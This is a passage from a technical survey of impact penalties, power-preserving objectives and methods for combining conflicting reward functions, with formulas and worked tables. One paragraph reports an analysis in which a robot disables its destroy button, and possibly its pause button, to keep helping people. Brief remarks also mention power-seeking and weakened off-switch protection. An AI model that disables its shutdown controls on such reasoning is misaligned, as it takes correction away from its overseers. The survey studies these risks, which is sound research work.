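$F(i)$ is the probability that the future task is to reach state $i$, with all states equally likely. $V_i^*(s)$ is the highest value the agent can attain on that task from state $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 at the end of the episode and $1-\gamma$ before it, and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count.

On its own, this bonus again gives the agent an incentive to interfere, because food that someone has eaten is no use for any future task. Krakovna and colleagues test for this formally by removing the primary reward and checking whether any policy gets a larger bonus than the default policy. In their smallest example, the world moves from a first state to a second by default and can't return, but the agent can hold it in the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding it there gives a larger bonus whenever the first state is more than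 1% as likely as the second to be the future goal.

Their solution was to compare the agent with an imaginary one that did nothing during the first task. If the agent could reach a future goal in $n$ steps and the imaginary one in $n'$, the agent's credit in a deterministic world is

$$\min\left(\gamma^{n},\, \gamma^{n'}\right)$$

The agent earns nothing for keeping a goal attainable if that goal would have been lost anyway, so it has no incentive to interfere with the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this rule removes interference in deterministic worlds, where it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The capped bonus neither rewards nor penalises the battery robot for saving goal A. The uncapped bonus would reward that, but it would also reward taking people's food away.

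The experiments compared this rule with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. Two further worlds had coins among two or three boxes, and the agent couldn't undo collecting a coin. The table gives the average number per episode of interferences in the sushi world and of side effects in the other worlds. The learned versions used a small neural network to estimate the values.

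| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large |
| Future tasks, no baseline, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

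When the task required something irreversible, the agent with the return bonus lost it whatever it did, so it took the quickest route and wedged every box. The future-tasks agent could still lose reward by doing further damage, so it had a reason to avoid it. The learned version was less reliable, and with three boxes it caused about a third of the possible damage. The researchers chose $\beta$ more realistically than in 2018, taking the largest value that still let the agent complete its visible task, or at least 90% of it in the learned version.

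### Do random goals protect the right one?

AUP rests on the claim that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one. The main evidence from the grid worlds is that just five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects. Turner and colleagues argue that if the values of different rewards were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". These values also seem related in everyday life. Going hiking, for example, makes it harder to get to the airport quickly and to do many other things in town.

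The result may depend on the size of the world. Suppose an agent can reach $N$ states and stay in whichever has the highest reward. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of them averages $N/(N+1)$. An accident that removes half of 20 states lowers this average from 0.952 to 0.909, a loss of about 4.5%. With 2,000 states, losing half lowers it by only 0.05%, because the remaining 1,000 almost always include one that is nearly as good. The calculation ignores travel time, which makes nearby states matter more, but it suggests that with purely random rewards, an accident in a large world would barely lower the best reward available. Relative reachability doesn't have this problem, because losing half the states gives a penalty of 0.5 however many there are, if travel time is again ignored.

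Turner and colleagues speculate that when an agent can see only part of the state, a small sample of auxiliary rewards somewhat relevant to its task would be enough to make it cautious. A company could train a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep the Q-functions from each job. These Q-functions would make the robot careful with vases, floors and machinery when it gets a more ambitious goal. This seems more promising than using random rewards, but one could no longer claim that the designer need not know anything about the right goal.

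Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, hopes that attainable utility preservation (AUP) will keep the right goal attainable, and reports that it also worked in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. He recasts the problem as a game in which a person reveals the goal only after the agent has been acting for a while. The agent's best strategy is to maximise its expected performance over the plausible goals. The designer must therefore state which goals are plausible, whereas using random rewards leaves that choice implicit.

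### When doing nothing is a bad yardstick

All these methods compare the agent's actions with a default, and doing nothing is sometimes a disastrous default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the agent stops steering. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats counts as having no impact. Following the road would be a better default, but the researchers know of no general way to define such defaults.

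In their later paper, they reply that the default is meant only to separate what the agent causes from what would happen anyway, and need not be safe. This answers the worry about the sushi, which the customer would eat with or without the robot. It is less convincing for the car, because the agent is already responsible for the steering.

A stepwise penalty can also let options disappear gradually. Suppose each step of some profitable activity lowers every auxiliary value by 1% compared with doing nothing. At $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty for each step is 0.0067. Losing half of the total value takes 69 such steps and incurs a total penalty of 0.46, compared with 0.34 for losing half at once. But if each step also brings a reward of 0.01, the reward always exceeds the penalty, so the agent keeps going. After 300 steps, only 5% of the original value is left, because the stepwise penalty doesn't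 limit the total loss. With the inaction baseline, the penalty would by then be about 0.64 at every step, so the agent would have had a strong reason to stop early. However, that baseline also creates an incentive to offset.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, deals with both problems by ranking goals instead of pricing them. The agent's five goals, in order, are to defer to people, keep the off-switch usable, tell the truth, have little impact and do its task. The fourth is a version of AUP for agents that can't see the whole state. It averages the changes in the expected auxiliary values:

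$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| \mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i] \right|$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are the auxiliary values, $b$ is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, and $b'$ is its predicted belief afterwards. Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that task reward can't outweigh the loss from an irreversible step, so the agent in the example above would stop at once. This is a problem for tasks that require irreversible steps. Nayebi's guarantees count any loss on the fourth goal as a failure, which would rule out breaking eggs for an omelette if some auxiliary goal needs whole eggs.

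For gradual losses, Nayebi adds a "control meter" between 0 and 1 that measures how much control people have lost. The designer assigns each action a number by which it pushes the meter up, and the agent may not take an action that raises the expected reading more than doing nothing would. Nayebi proves that, as long as the agent commits no violation, the probability of the meter ever passing a level $x$ in $T$ rounds is at most

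$$e^{-x^2/(2T)}$$

This guarantee is very weak, because over 100 rounds it allows up to a 99.9% probability that people lose more than half of their control. The rule against actions worse than the no-op provides more of the protection, but it depends on the designer having rated every action correctly.

### Whose options does the penalty protect?

AUP's Q-values describe what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. If a robot keeps the only key to a storeroom, it can still fetch anything inside, so its auxiliary values hardly change, but nobody else can get in. Conversely, a robot that wears out its own gripper can no longer achieve many auxiliary goals, though its owner loses only the use of the robot. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes this objection to both AUP and relative reachability. Turner also says in his thesis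 that it offers no method that reliably stops agents from seeking power.

Heitzig and Potham replace the agent's options with people's. For each person $h$ and each possible goal $g$, the robot estimates $C_h^g(s)$, roughly the discounted probability that this person would attain the goal, given how people tend to behave and what the robot will do. It doesn't try to guess which goal the person actually has. The person's power, in bits, is

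$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The recommended value is $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable options. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the squared probabilities sum to $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ and the person has 0 bits.

To combine several people, they use a rule close to soft maximin:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

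With $\xi = 1$, two people with 1 bit each give a sum of $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. If one of them loses that last choice, that person's term alone becomes 1, so no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss. The robot favours actions that raise the score over the long run, but does not always choose them, because the measure might omit something important.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A person in a grid world stood behind a locked door that only the robot could open, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. An AUP agent would have had no reason to do this, because the door stays locked by default. The test had one person and one layout, so it shows only that the idea can work.

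Under this measure, giving a person more options doesn't always give them more power, because people make mistakes. If a person chooses less reliably as the number of options grows, the robot should offer about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options, where $\beta_h$ measures how consistently the person picks the best one. With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about six. The robot would also ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, partly because waiting lets the person change their mind.

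Protecting people's options can give the robot reasons to protect itself. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot with a pause button and a destroy button will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it provides. If it contributes enough to a person's power, it may disable the pause button too. AUP penalises gains to discourage this kind of behaviour. The robot might also do research that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power also grows, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

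The measure has a further weakness as a way of keeping each particular goal attainable. Because of one of its axioms, a person's power depends on how many goals they can attain and how reliably, but not on which goals these are. If the robot makes one goal unattainable but makes another as attainable as the first was, the score stays the same. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues raised this objection to an older measure of control called empowerment, using the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. AUP would count both the loss of one goal and the gain of the other.

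## Combining conflicting rewards when it is unclear which is right

The combination rules above mostly assume that each reward specifies its goal correctly. Sometimes a designer has two reward functions that are both supposed to capture what one person wants, but they disagree. For example, a household robot might infer from what Alice says that she wants avocado toast, but from what she usually eats that she prefers cake. At least one of these rewards is wrong, and choosing how to weight toast against cake will not show which. The robot can represent its uncertainty as a probability distribution over rewards. Whether both dishes remain attainable depends on how the robot builds and uses that distribution.

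### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with a single reward that may be wrong. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward and tests it on maps of grass and dirt, where it works well. The robot then goes to work somewhere with lava, which she hadn't considered, and the reward gives it no reason to avoid the lava.

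Their idea is that engineers adjust a reward until the robot behaves well in the training environment. The finished reward is therefore good evidence about the behaviour they want there, and poor evidence about anything else. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the type of terrain, with true weights $w$. Let $\mathcal{F}(\tilde w)$ be the feature expectations of a robot that optimises the written weights $\tilde w$ in the training environment. The probability that the engineer writes $\tilde w$ is then

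$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \mathcal{F}(\tilde w)}$$

The constant $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Bayes' rule turns the formula into a probability for every candidate $w$. An exact calculation would compare the written reward with every other reward she could have written. Each comparison requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations.

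Since the training maps have no lava, the robot's total for lava there is always 0, and every weight for lava fits the evidence equally well. The robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, even if the engineer wrote a weight for it.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. A robot that combined this inference with cautious planning reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. It also avoided lava when it received 50 raw sensor readings and no lava feature. All methods did worse when a classifier sorted each cell into one of the three known types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

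### One reward for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, applied the same idea to several rewards. Designers who want one reward to work everywhere often find that fixing the robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let them write a separate reward for each environment instead, and treated all of these rewards as evidence about one true reward:

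$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

where $M_i$ is the environment for which the designer wrote reward $i$. The formula assumes that the designer wrote each reward independently of the others.

For example, suppose a designer thinks that crossing a patch of grass is as bad as walking three extra steps. On a map where the detour takes two extra steps, any grass penalty above 2 produces the right route, and the designer might write 10. On a map where the detour takes five extra steps, any penalty below 5 works, and the designer might write 1. The average, 5.5, produces the wrong route on the second map. Inferring the penalty from the routes instead places it between 2 and 5.

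In one study, 30 people designed rewards for five grid-world maps. In another, 60 people tuned four weights for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. On average across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all of them, and lost 69.8% less return in new environments. The advantage largely disappeared when every environment contained all five features, since the designer then had to consider them all at once. Participants also saw the path they had to reproduce, which a real designer would have to work out.

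### Why a distribution over rewards isn't enough

An agent with a distribution over rewards might seem bound to act cautiously, but if it simply maximises its expected return, the uncertainty drops out. For any policy $\pi$ with feature expectations $\mathcal{F}^\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[w \cdot \mathcal{F}^\pi\right] = \mathbb{E}[w] \cdot \mathcal{F}^\pi$$

The features a policy collects don't depend on which reward is right, so the agent acts as if the mean reward were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in an appendix. Ratner and colleagues planned with the mean and acknowledged that this ignores the uncertainty.

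If lava is equally likely to have a weight of −10 or +10, its mean weight is 0, so the robot drives straight across. If cake is the right dish with probability 0.6 and toast with probability 0.4, the robot immediately uses its only flour on a cake, just as it would if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. The spread of the distribution matters only if the agent can expect to learn more, or if the designer penalises it for taking risks or closing off options.

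Hadfield-Menell and colleagues penalised risk. They sampled several sets of weights from the distribution and planned for the worst case among them, which made the robot treat lava as dangerous. They found it much more reliable to pick the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route, because each terrain then needs only one set of weights that is pessimistic about it, rather than a single set that is pessimistic about every terrain.

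Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose one candidate reward gives two actions 5 and 2, and another gives them 3 and 4. The first action's worst case is 3 and the second's is 2, so the agent takes the first. If the designer measures everything relative to the second action, the first scores 3 or −1 and the second always scores 0, so the agent takes the second. Among the reference points tested, the average features from training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

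This kind of caution doesn't help with cake and toast. Each dish is worthless in its worst case so, as under maximin, the robot has no reason to prefer either to doing nothing. Worst-case planning would also make a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the key to using the distribution well would be to ask the designer further questions.

### When the evidence contradicts itself

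Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, studied the case where two learned rewards conflict. Multiplying the evidence, as in the formula for separate environments, works if the assumptions behind each reward are right. If they are wrong, every candidate reward makes at least one piece of evidence nearly impossible, and the result can be meaningless.

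Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that Alice wants cake, toast or pasta. One method gives toast a probability of about 0.99, pasta 0.01 and cake 0.00001. The other gives the same numbers with cake and toast exchanged. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them gives pasta about 0.83, even though both methods gave it only 0.01. If the smallest probability were 0.0001 instead, the three dishes would come out almost equal. The result therefore depends on tiny probabilities that neither method can be expected to estimate accurately.

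Krasheninnikov and colleagues agree that better models of human behavior help, for example models that allow for people saying things to impress their friends or eating cake in a moment of weakness. But they think nobody is likely to get such a model entirely right, so they want the robot to fall back on a broader distribution over reward functions when its sources conflict.

### Stopping before the irreversible step

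Whether a distribution is good depends on how it will be used. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider an agent that maximises expected reward and can gather more information as it acts. It can't resolve every uncertainty first, because a robot shouldn't have to learn how to paint the walls before it bakes a cake. It therefore has to balance earning reward now, learning about the reward, and keeping its options open. Existing algorithms that handled all three together needed too much computation and worked only where the agent was not at risk of losing options, so the researchers analysed learning and option value separately.

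To keep options open, they modified attainable utility preservation (AUP). Their penalty averages over the distribution of rewards and counts only losses compared with the no-op:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max\left(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\ 0\right)\right]$$

They also moved the penalty out of the reward. The agent computes its Q-values for the task as usual and subtracts the penalty only when it chooses an action:

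$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left(Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)\right)$$

For example, suppose the robot has one piece of dough, which can become a cake or toast. Alice is equally likely to want either, the dish she wants is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.98. Making a cake now has an expected return of 0.50, and waiting one step has an expected return of 0.49. If Alice wanted toast, making the cake loses an attainable value of 0.98, so its expected impact is 0.49.

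When the penalty applies to the choice of action, the robot compares $0.50 - 0.49\lambda$ for baking with 0.49 for waiting, so it waits at any $\lambda$ above about 0.02. If the penalty were part of the reward, waiting would only postpone the penalty. The robot would bake immediately at any $\lambda$ below about 1.02, and above that it would have no reason even to make the dough. The modified rule therefore lets the agent start a plan whose last step is irreversible, but stops it before that step.

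The Q-value of waiting is calculated as if the robot will bake at the next step, but the same calculation will then make it wait again. If nobody tells it anything, it therefore holds the dough forever. If Alice tells it that she wants cake, the penalty disappears and it bakes.

By counting only losses, the modified rule also gives up AUP's protection against an agent that disables its off-switch.

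### Four requirements for the distribution

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose four desiderata for a combined distribution. The two input rewards have weights $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$.

Giving some probability to rewards that mix the inputs' weights protects against errors in single features. If each weight has a small, independent chance of being wrong, then where the inputs differ on a feature, one of them is probably right. The true reward may take its cake weight from one input and its toast weight from the other, so the distribution should include every such mixture. If the inputs differ on ten features, there are 1,024 rewards to include. If the robot will stay in the environment where it learned, the distribution only has to include rewards that lead to the same behaviour as these mixtures.

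Giving some probability to trade-offs between those of the two input rewards covers the case in which both exaggerate. Suppose an assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who has said she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap ones. One input reward values saving an hour at 9 dollars, and the other at about 11 cents.

| Flight | Value of an hour at which it is best |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | Below $0.25 |
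| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | Above $3 |

The input rewards are highest for the two extreme flights. An assistant that considers only those rewards would never ask Alice about the flights in the middle, one of which may suit her best.

Informativeness means that if both input rewards lead to the same behaviour, rewards drawn from the distribution should lead to it too. In the strong version, this holds for each feature separately. If both input rewards make the robot use soap to wash dishes, every reward in the distribution must do so too, and the robot never has to ask about soap. The medium version applies only when the input rewards lead to the same expected totals on every feature. The weak version applies only when all the mixed rewards lead to the same totals as well. Without a requirement like this, a cautious agent has so many possibilities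 to protect that it may do nothing.

Finally, behaviour balance requires the distribution to lead to each input reward's behaviour about equally often. Otherwise, one option gets so little weight that the penalty for losing it no longer deters the agent from doing so.

Informativeness trades off against support on mixed weights. The more the robot relies on what the two input reward functions agree on, the less protection it has when both are wrong.

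### A feature that both rewards secured

Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a four-state example to show how adding rewards can violate strong informativeness. The agent starts in one state and moves permanently to one of the other three. Each state has three features, and one input reward counts only the first feature while the other counts only the second.

| State | Features | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
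|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Optimizing either reward alone leads the agent to a state where the third feature is 1, but optimizing their sum leads it to C, where that feature is 0. If the third feature is that the kitchen is still standing, the agent loses the kitchen by optimizing the sum, though it would have preserved it under either reward alone. Unequal weights rarely help, because the agent still chooses C whenever the first reward's weight is between 0.1 and 0.9.

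The example can also support the opposite conclusion. Neither reward gives the third feature any weight, so the agreement may be an accident. In that case, C is an excellent compromise that achieves 90% of the maximum under each reward, but strong informativeness rules it out. We can't tell from the rewards alone which reading is right.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that mixes behaviours instead of weights, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). To draw one reward from the distribution, the algorithm takes these steps:

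1. Draw a number $b$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent that optimises $\theta^1$ with probability $b$, and otherwise from an agent that optimises $\theta^2$.
3. Find one reward that explains the whole set, as if a single person had produced it.

The last step uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The version here, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes a noisy agent whose action probabilities are

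$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{k\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

where $V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent nearly always picks the best action if the difference is large, and picks almost at random if it is small. A higher $k$ makes it less noisy. Suppose seven of ten trajectories end with cake and three with toast. In a simple choice between the two, the inferred reward has to value cake more by $\ln(7/3)/k$, which is 0.85 for $k = 1$ and 0.085 for $k = 10$.

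In the experiments, both parameters of the Beta distribution were 0.5, so about 41% of draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9. Many sampled rewards therefore come almost entirely from one input's behaviour.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Let $\mathcal{F}^1$ and $\mathcal{F}^2$ be the feature expectations that the input rewards lead to. Theorem 1 states that every reward $\theta$ in MIRD's distribution leads to a mixture of the two:

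$$\mathcal{F}^\theta = \alpha \mathcal{F}^1 + (1-\alpha) \mathcal{F}^2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If a fraction $b$ of the trajectories come from the first reward and the rest come from the second, the average features across all trajectories are $b\mathcal{F}^1 + (1-b)\mathcal{F}^2$. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward for which a noisy agent has the same average features as the data, so $\alpha = b$. This assumes that each group's average features equal their expected value, which takes many trajectories if behaviour varies.

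Strong informativeness follows because, if both inputs lead to the same total for a feature, any mixture of them does too. When the Beta distribution is symmetric, the mixtures favour neither input, which gives behaviour balance.

Theorem 2 concerns how badly things can go. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights, and let $G_1 = \theta^* \cdot \mathcal{F}^1$ and $G_2 = \theta^* \cdot \mathcal{F}^2$ be the true expected returns from following each input. By Theorem 1, following a reward from the distribution gives

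$$\theta^* \cdot \mathcal{F}^\theta = \alpha G_1 + (1-\alpha) G_2 \ \ge\ \min(G_1, G_2)$$

If an agent would earn a true return of 10 by following one input reward and 2 by following the other, it will earn between 2 and 10 by following any sampled reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound of its kind, since the agent earns at least as much by following the worst sampled reward as by following the worse input.

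The bound applies to an agent that draws one reward and follows it, with the same $k$ and in the same environment. It doesn't cover an agent that maximises the mean of many sampled rewards, because the average of two rewards can lead somewhere that neither would, as the four-state example shows. It also doesn't cover the cautious agent that the distribution was designed for. If Alice likes both dishes and the robot keeps waiting with its dough, she gets less than either input reward would have given her. The bound also doesn't rule out flooding the kitchen if both input rewards would lead to that.

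MIRD can't find intermediate trade-offs either. In the flight example, the average price in dollars and average duration in hours add up to 10 for every mixture of the cheapest and shortest flights. For the two middle flights, the sums are 7 and 8, so no mixture reproduces them.

### The variant and its competitors

The variant MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates trajectories from all the mixed rewards instead of only the two inputs. This provides support on mixed weights and intermediate trade-offs, but satisfies only the weak version of informativeness instead of the strong one.

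Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared both versions with five simpler methods that work directly on the weights:

- Additive uses the single reward $\theta^1 + \alpha\theta^2$, the kind of weighted sum that Harsanyi's theorem supports.
- Gaussian treats each input as the truth plus random noise. With the settings in the experiments, the result is a bell curve around the average of the inputs, with a variance of 0.5 for every weight.
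- Blended inputs draws a random $b$ and uses $b\theta^1 + (1-b)\theta^2$.
- Blended mixtures does the same with all the mixed rewards.
- Uniform points picks one of the mixed rewards at random, without blending.

The table gives the researchers' own assessment.

| Method | Strongest informativeness met | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Behaviour balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Medium | No | No | No |
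| Gaussian | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blended inputs | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Blended mixtures | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Blended inputs meets the medium version because a policy that is best for both inputs is also best for any blend of them. But it can leave out a mixed reward. For example, if the inputs are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), it leaves out the mixture (0, 0, 1), because the first two weights of every blend add up to 1.

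The comparison leaves out an even simpler method, tossing a coin to choose between the two original rewards. By the definitions above, it would get the same marks as MIRD in every column and would also have the guarantee of Theorem 2. Unlike the coin toss, MIRD puts the rewards on a common scale. It infers each reward from behaviour, so an input doesn't gain influence just because it was written in larger numbers.

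### The Cooking environment

To test the methods, Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent can move, cook or do nothing. The features are the numbers of jars of flour, pieces of dough, cakes, avocado toasts and servings of pasta. The agent can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast. No step can be undone, so turning flour into dough rules out making pasta from it but still allows either cake or toast.

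The agent used the modified AUP rule with a discount factor of 0.98 and, except in the last test, a penalty weight of 1. The researchers ran each test with five random seeds. They set most input rewards by hand, but in one test they learned an input reward with a method called reward learning by simulating the past, which infers what people want from how they have left their surroundings.

One input reward function gave cake a weight of 3 and toast a weight of 0, and the other reversed these. Both gave pasta a weight of 1. The table also shows the results of a test in which both inputs favoured cake.

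| Method | Cake against toast | Both favour cake |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
| Blended inputs | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| MIRD | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| Gaussian | Keeps the flour | Does not make cake |
| Blended mixtures | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| Uniform points | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

The four mixed rewards explain the difference in the first test. One of them takes the 0 for cake and the 0 for toast, which makes pasta the best dish. Methods that include this reward protect the flour. Under a blend of the inputs, cake gets $3b$ and toast gets $3(1-b)$, so one of them always has a weight of at least 1.5 and pasta is never the best dish. MIRD uses only trajectories that end in cake or toast, and never infers a reward for making pasta.

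The researchers scored this test twice. Under the requirement for support on mixed weights, the right behaviour is to keep the flour, because both high weights might be errors. Under strong informativeness, the right behaviour is to make dough, because an agent following either input reward alone would never make pasta. Each method that passes one version fails the other. Additive fails the first and passes the second, but it passes only because it makes dough on its way to a finished dish. The experiment can't settle which result counts as a success, because that depends on how the designer thinks the rewards went wrong.

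In the second test, the two rewards agreed. The kitchen already contained a cake, from which the learning method inferred a weight of about 0.1 for cake and almost zero for the other features. The handwritten reward gave cake a weight of 1 and the other dishes 0. The agent should therefore bake another cake, and it did with every method except Gaussian.

The Gaussian distribution for the cake weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves about a 22% chance that cake is bad. In the units of the dough example, the expected loss from baking an unwanted cake is about 0.09, while waiting one step loses only 2% of 0.55, or about 0.01. The agent therefore keeps waiting, although both sources favour cake. The designer sets the width of the distribution through a noise setting, so the width does not depend on how well the sources agree.

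The last test used rewards of different sizes. One input gave toast a weight of 1, and the other gave cake a weight $x$ between 0.01 and 0.7. The researchers also varied the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 5. The agent should make dough and stop, since it can't know which dish Alice wants.

For a coin toss between the two inputs, the same arithmetic shows that the agent makes toast whenever $\lambda x$ is below about 0.02. A penalty weight of 0.03 is enough to prevent this at $x = 0.7$, but at $x = 0.01$ the weight must be above 2. Additive always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF let toast overwhelm cake least often, as expected if inferring rewards from behaviour puts them on a common scale. That scale can't be entirely independent of the inputs, because a noisy agent with a very small reward for cake would not reliably make a cake.

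MIRD did better here than MIRD-IF, and Blended inputs did better than Blended mixtures. The mixed weights for toast and cake are (0, 0), (0, $x$), (1, 0) and (1, $x$). Only one of these makes cake the best dish, and two favour toast. By this count, Uniform points and MIRD-IF are less balanced than they appear in the researchers' table.

In some runs with MIRD and MIRD-IF, the agent did nothing. If every simulated trajectory in a set ends in toast, the inference may assign negative weights to cake and even to dough, although weights of 0 would also explain the trajectories. The AUP rule then treats making dough as a possible loss. Doing nothing keeps every option open, but the agent also doesn't take a step that would have been useful for both dishes.

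Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD for most uses and MIRD-IF where robustness matters more. They add that Uniform points also works well if the only aim is to preserve option value. It needs no simulated trajectories or inverse reinforcement learning, so a designer with that aim has little reason to use a more complicated method if the two rewards are on similar scales.

### Learning which reward is right

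In the Cooking tests, the agent receives no new information, and each test ends when it stops with its flour or dough. The results therefore show which options the agent keeps open, but not whether it would later ask a useful question and serve the right dish. Krasheninnikov and colleagues left active learning, in which an agent chooses its own questions, for future work.

Their method also requires a small world with known rules and rewards that are linear in the features. Every sampled reward takes a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which could require too much computation to be practical in a realistic environment. They suggest using neural networks to represent the distribution. They note that strong informativeness may be too strict for active learning, because it gives some rewards a probability of exactly 0, which no answer from Alice can then raise.

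In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), an agent repeatedly offered a person a few candidate rewards and asked which led to the best behaviour. It chose the candidates so that the answer would reduce its uncertainty the most. Liampas grouped 12 × 12 grid worlds into batches and asked the same question separately in each world, because the best candidate in one may not be the best in another. While the agent was still uncertain, it planned either for the worst sampled reward or for the average minus a penalty for variance. The variance penalty has the same drawback as worst-case planning. Liampas reports that the method was more efficient and accurate than earlier ones and adapted quickly to new features.

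When answers come from several people, it also matters whom the agent asks. In *Active reward learning from multiple teachers*, Barnett (2023) found that evaluating the sources of feedback makes reward learning more accurate and efficient. The robot in the kitchen may learn more by asking someone who knows Alice's diet than by looking again at what she ate last week.

Recent work has returned to multiplying the evidence, now with neural networks. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. It assumes that one hidden reward explains all of this feedback and gives each type its own probability model. A stop, for example, becomes more likely as the agent's mistakes add up. The method learns a distribution over rewards, and the designer doesn't have to set a weight for each type of feedback. Baur and colleagues report that combining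 the feedback gave better results than any single type, and policies that coped better with changes to the environment.

This approach suits feedback that is incomplete in different ways, like the feedback from Ratner's separate environments. Alice's choice between cake and toast is harder because the sources contradict each other, and multiplying their evidence requires an accurate model of each source. The distribution that Baur and colleagues learn can help a designer check how consistent the types of feedback are, but the designer still has to decide what to do when they disagree.

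Another option is to train a policy against a whole set of plausible rewards, so that the designer doesn't have to specify how likely each one is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method like this, in which the set contains the rewards that remain sufficiently correlated with the true one. But a policy that does acceptably under every plausible reward may still use up the flour, unless the training also gives it a chance to find out what Alice wants before it cooks.

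## How toy environments test whether goals stay attainable

The Cooking tests ended before anyone told the robot which dish Alice wanted. A full test of attainability has to continue after the robot is told. It needs a visible reward for the agent to pursue, a hidden score for what the designer really wants, and at least one step that the agent can't undo. It also needs a moment at which the goal may change, which the best-known toy environments lack.

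### A visible reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for such tests with worlds of at most 10 × 10 cells. In some of them, the agent learns from a reward function, while the experimenters judge it by a different performance function that it never sees.

One of these worlds is the source of the box-pushing tasks in earlier sections. The agent gets 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 point per step. The hidden score also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The totals for the two routes come from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world:

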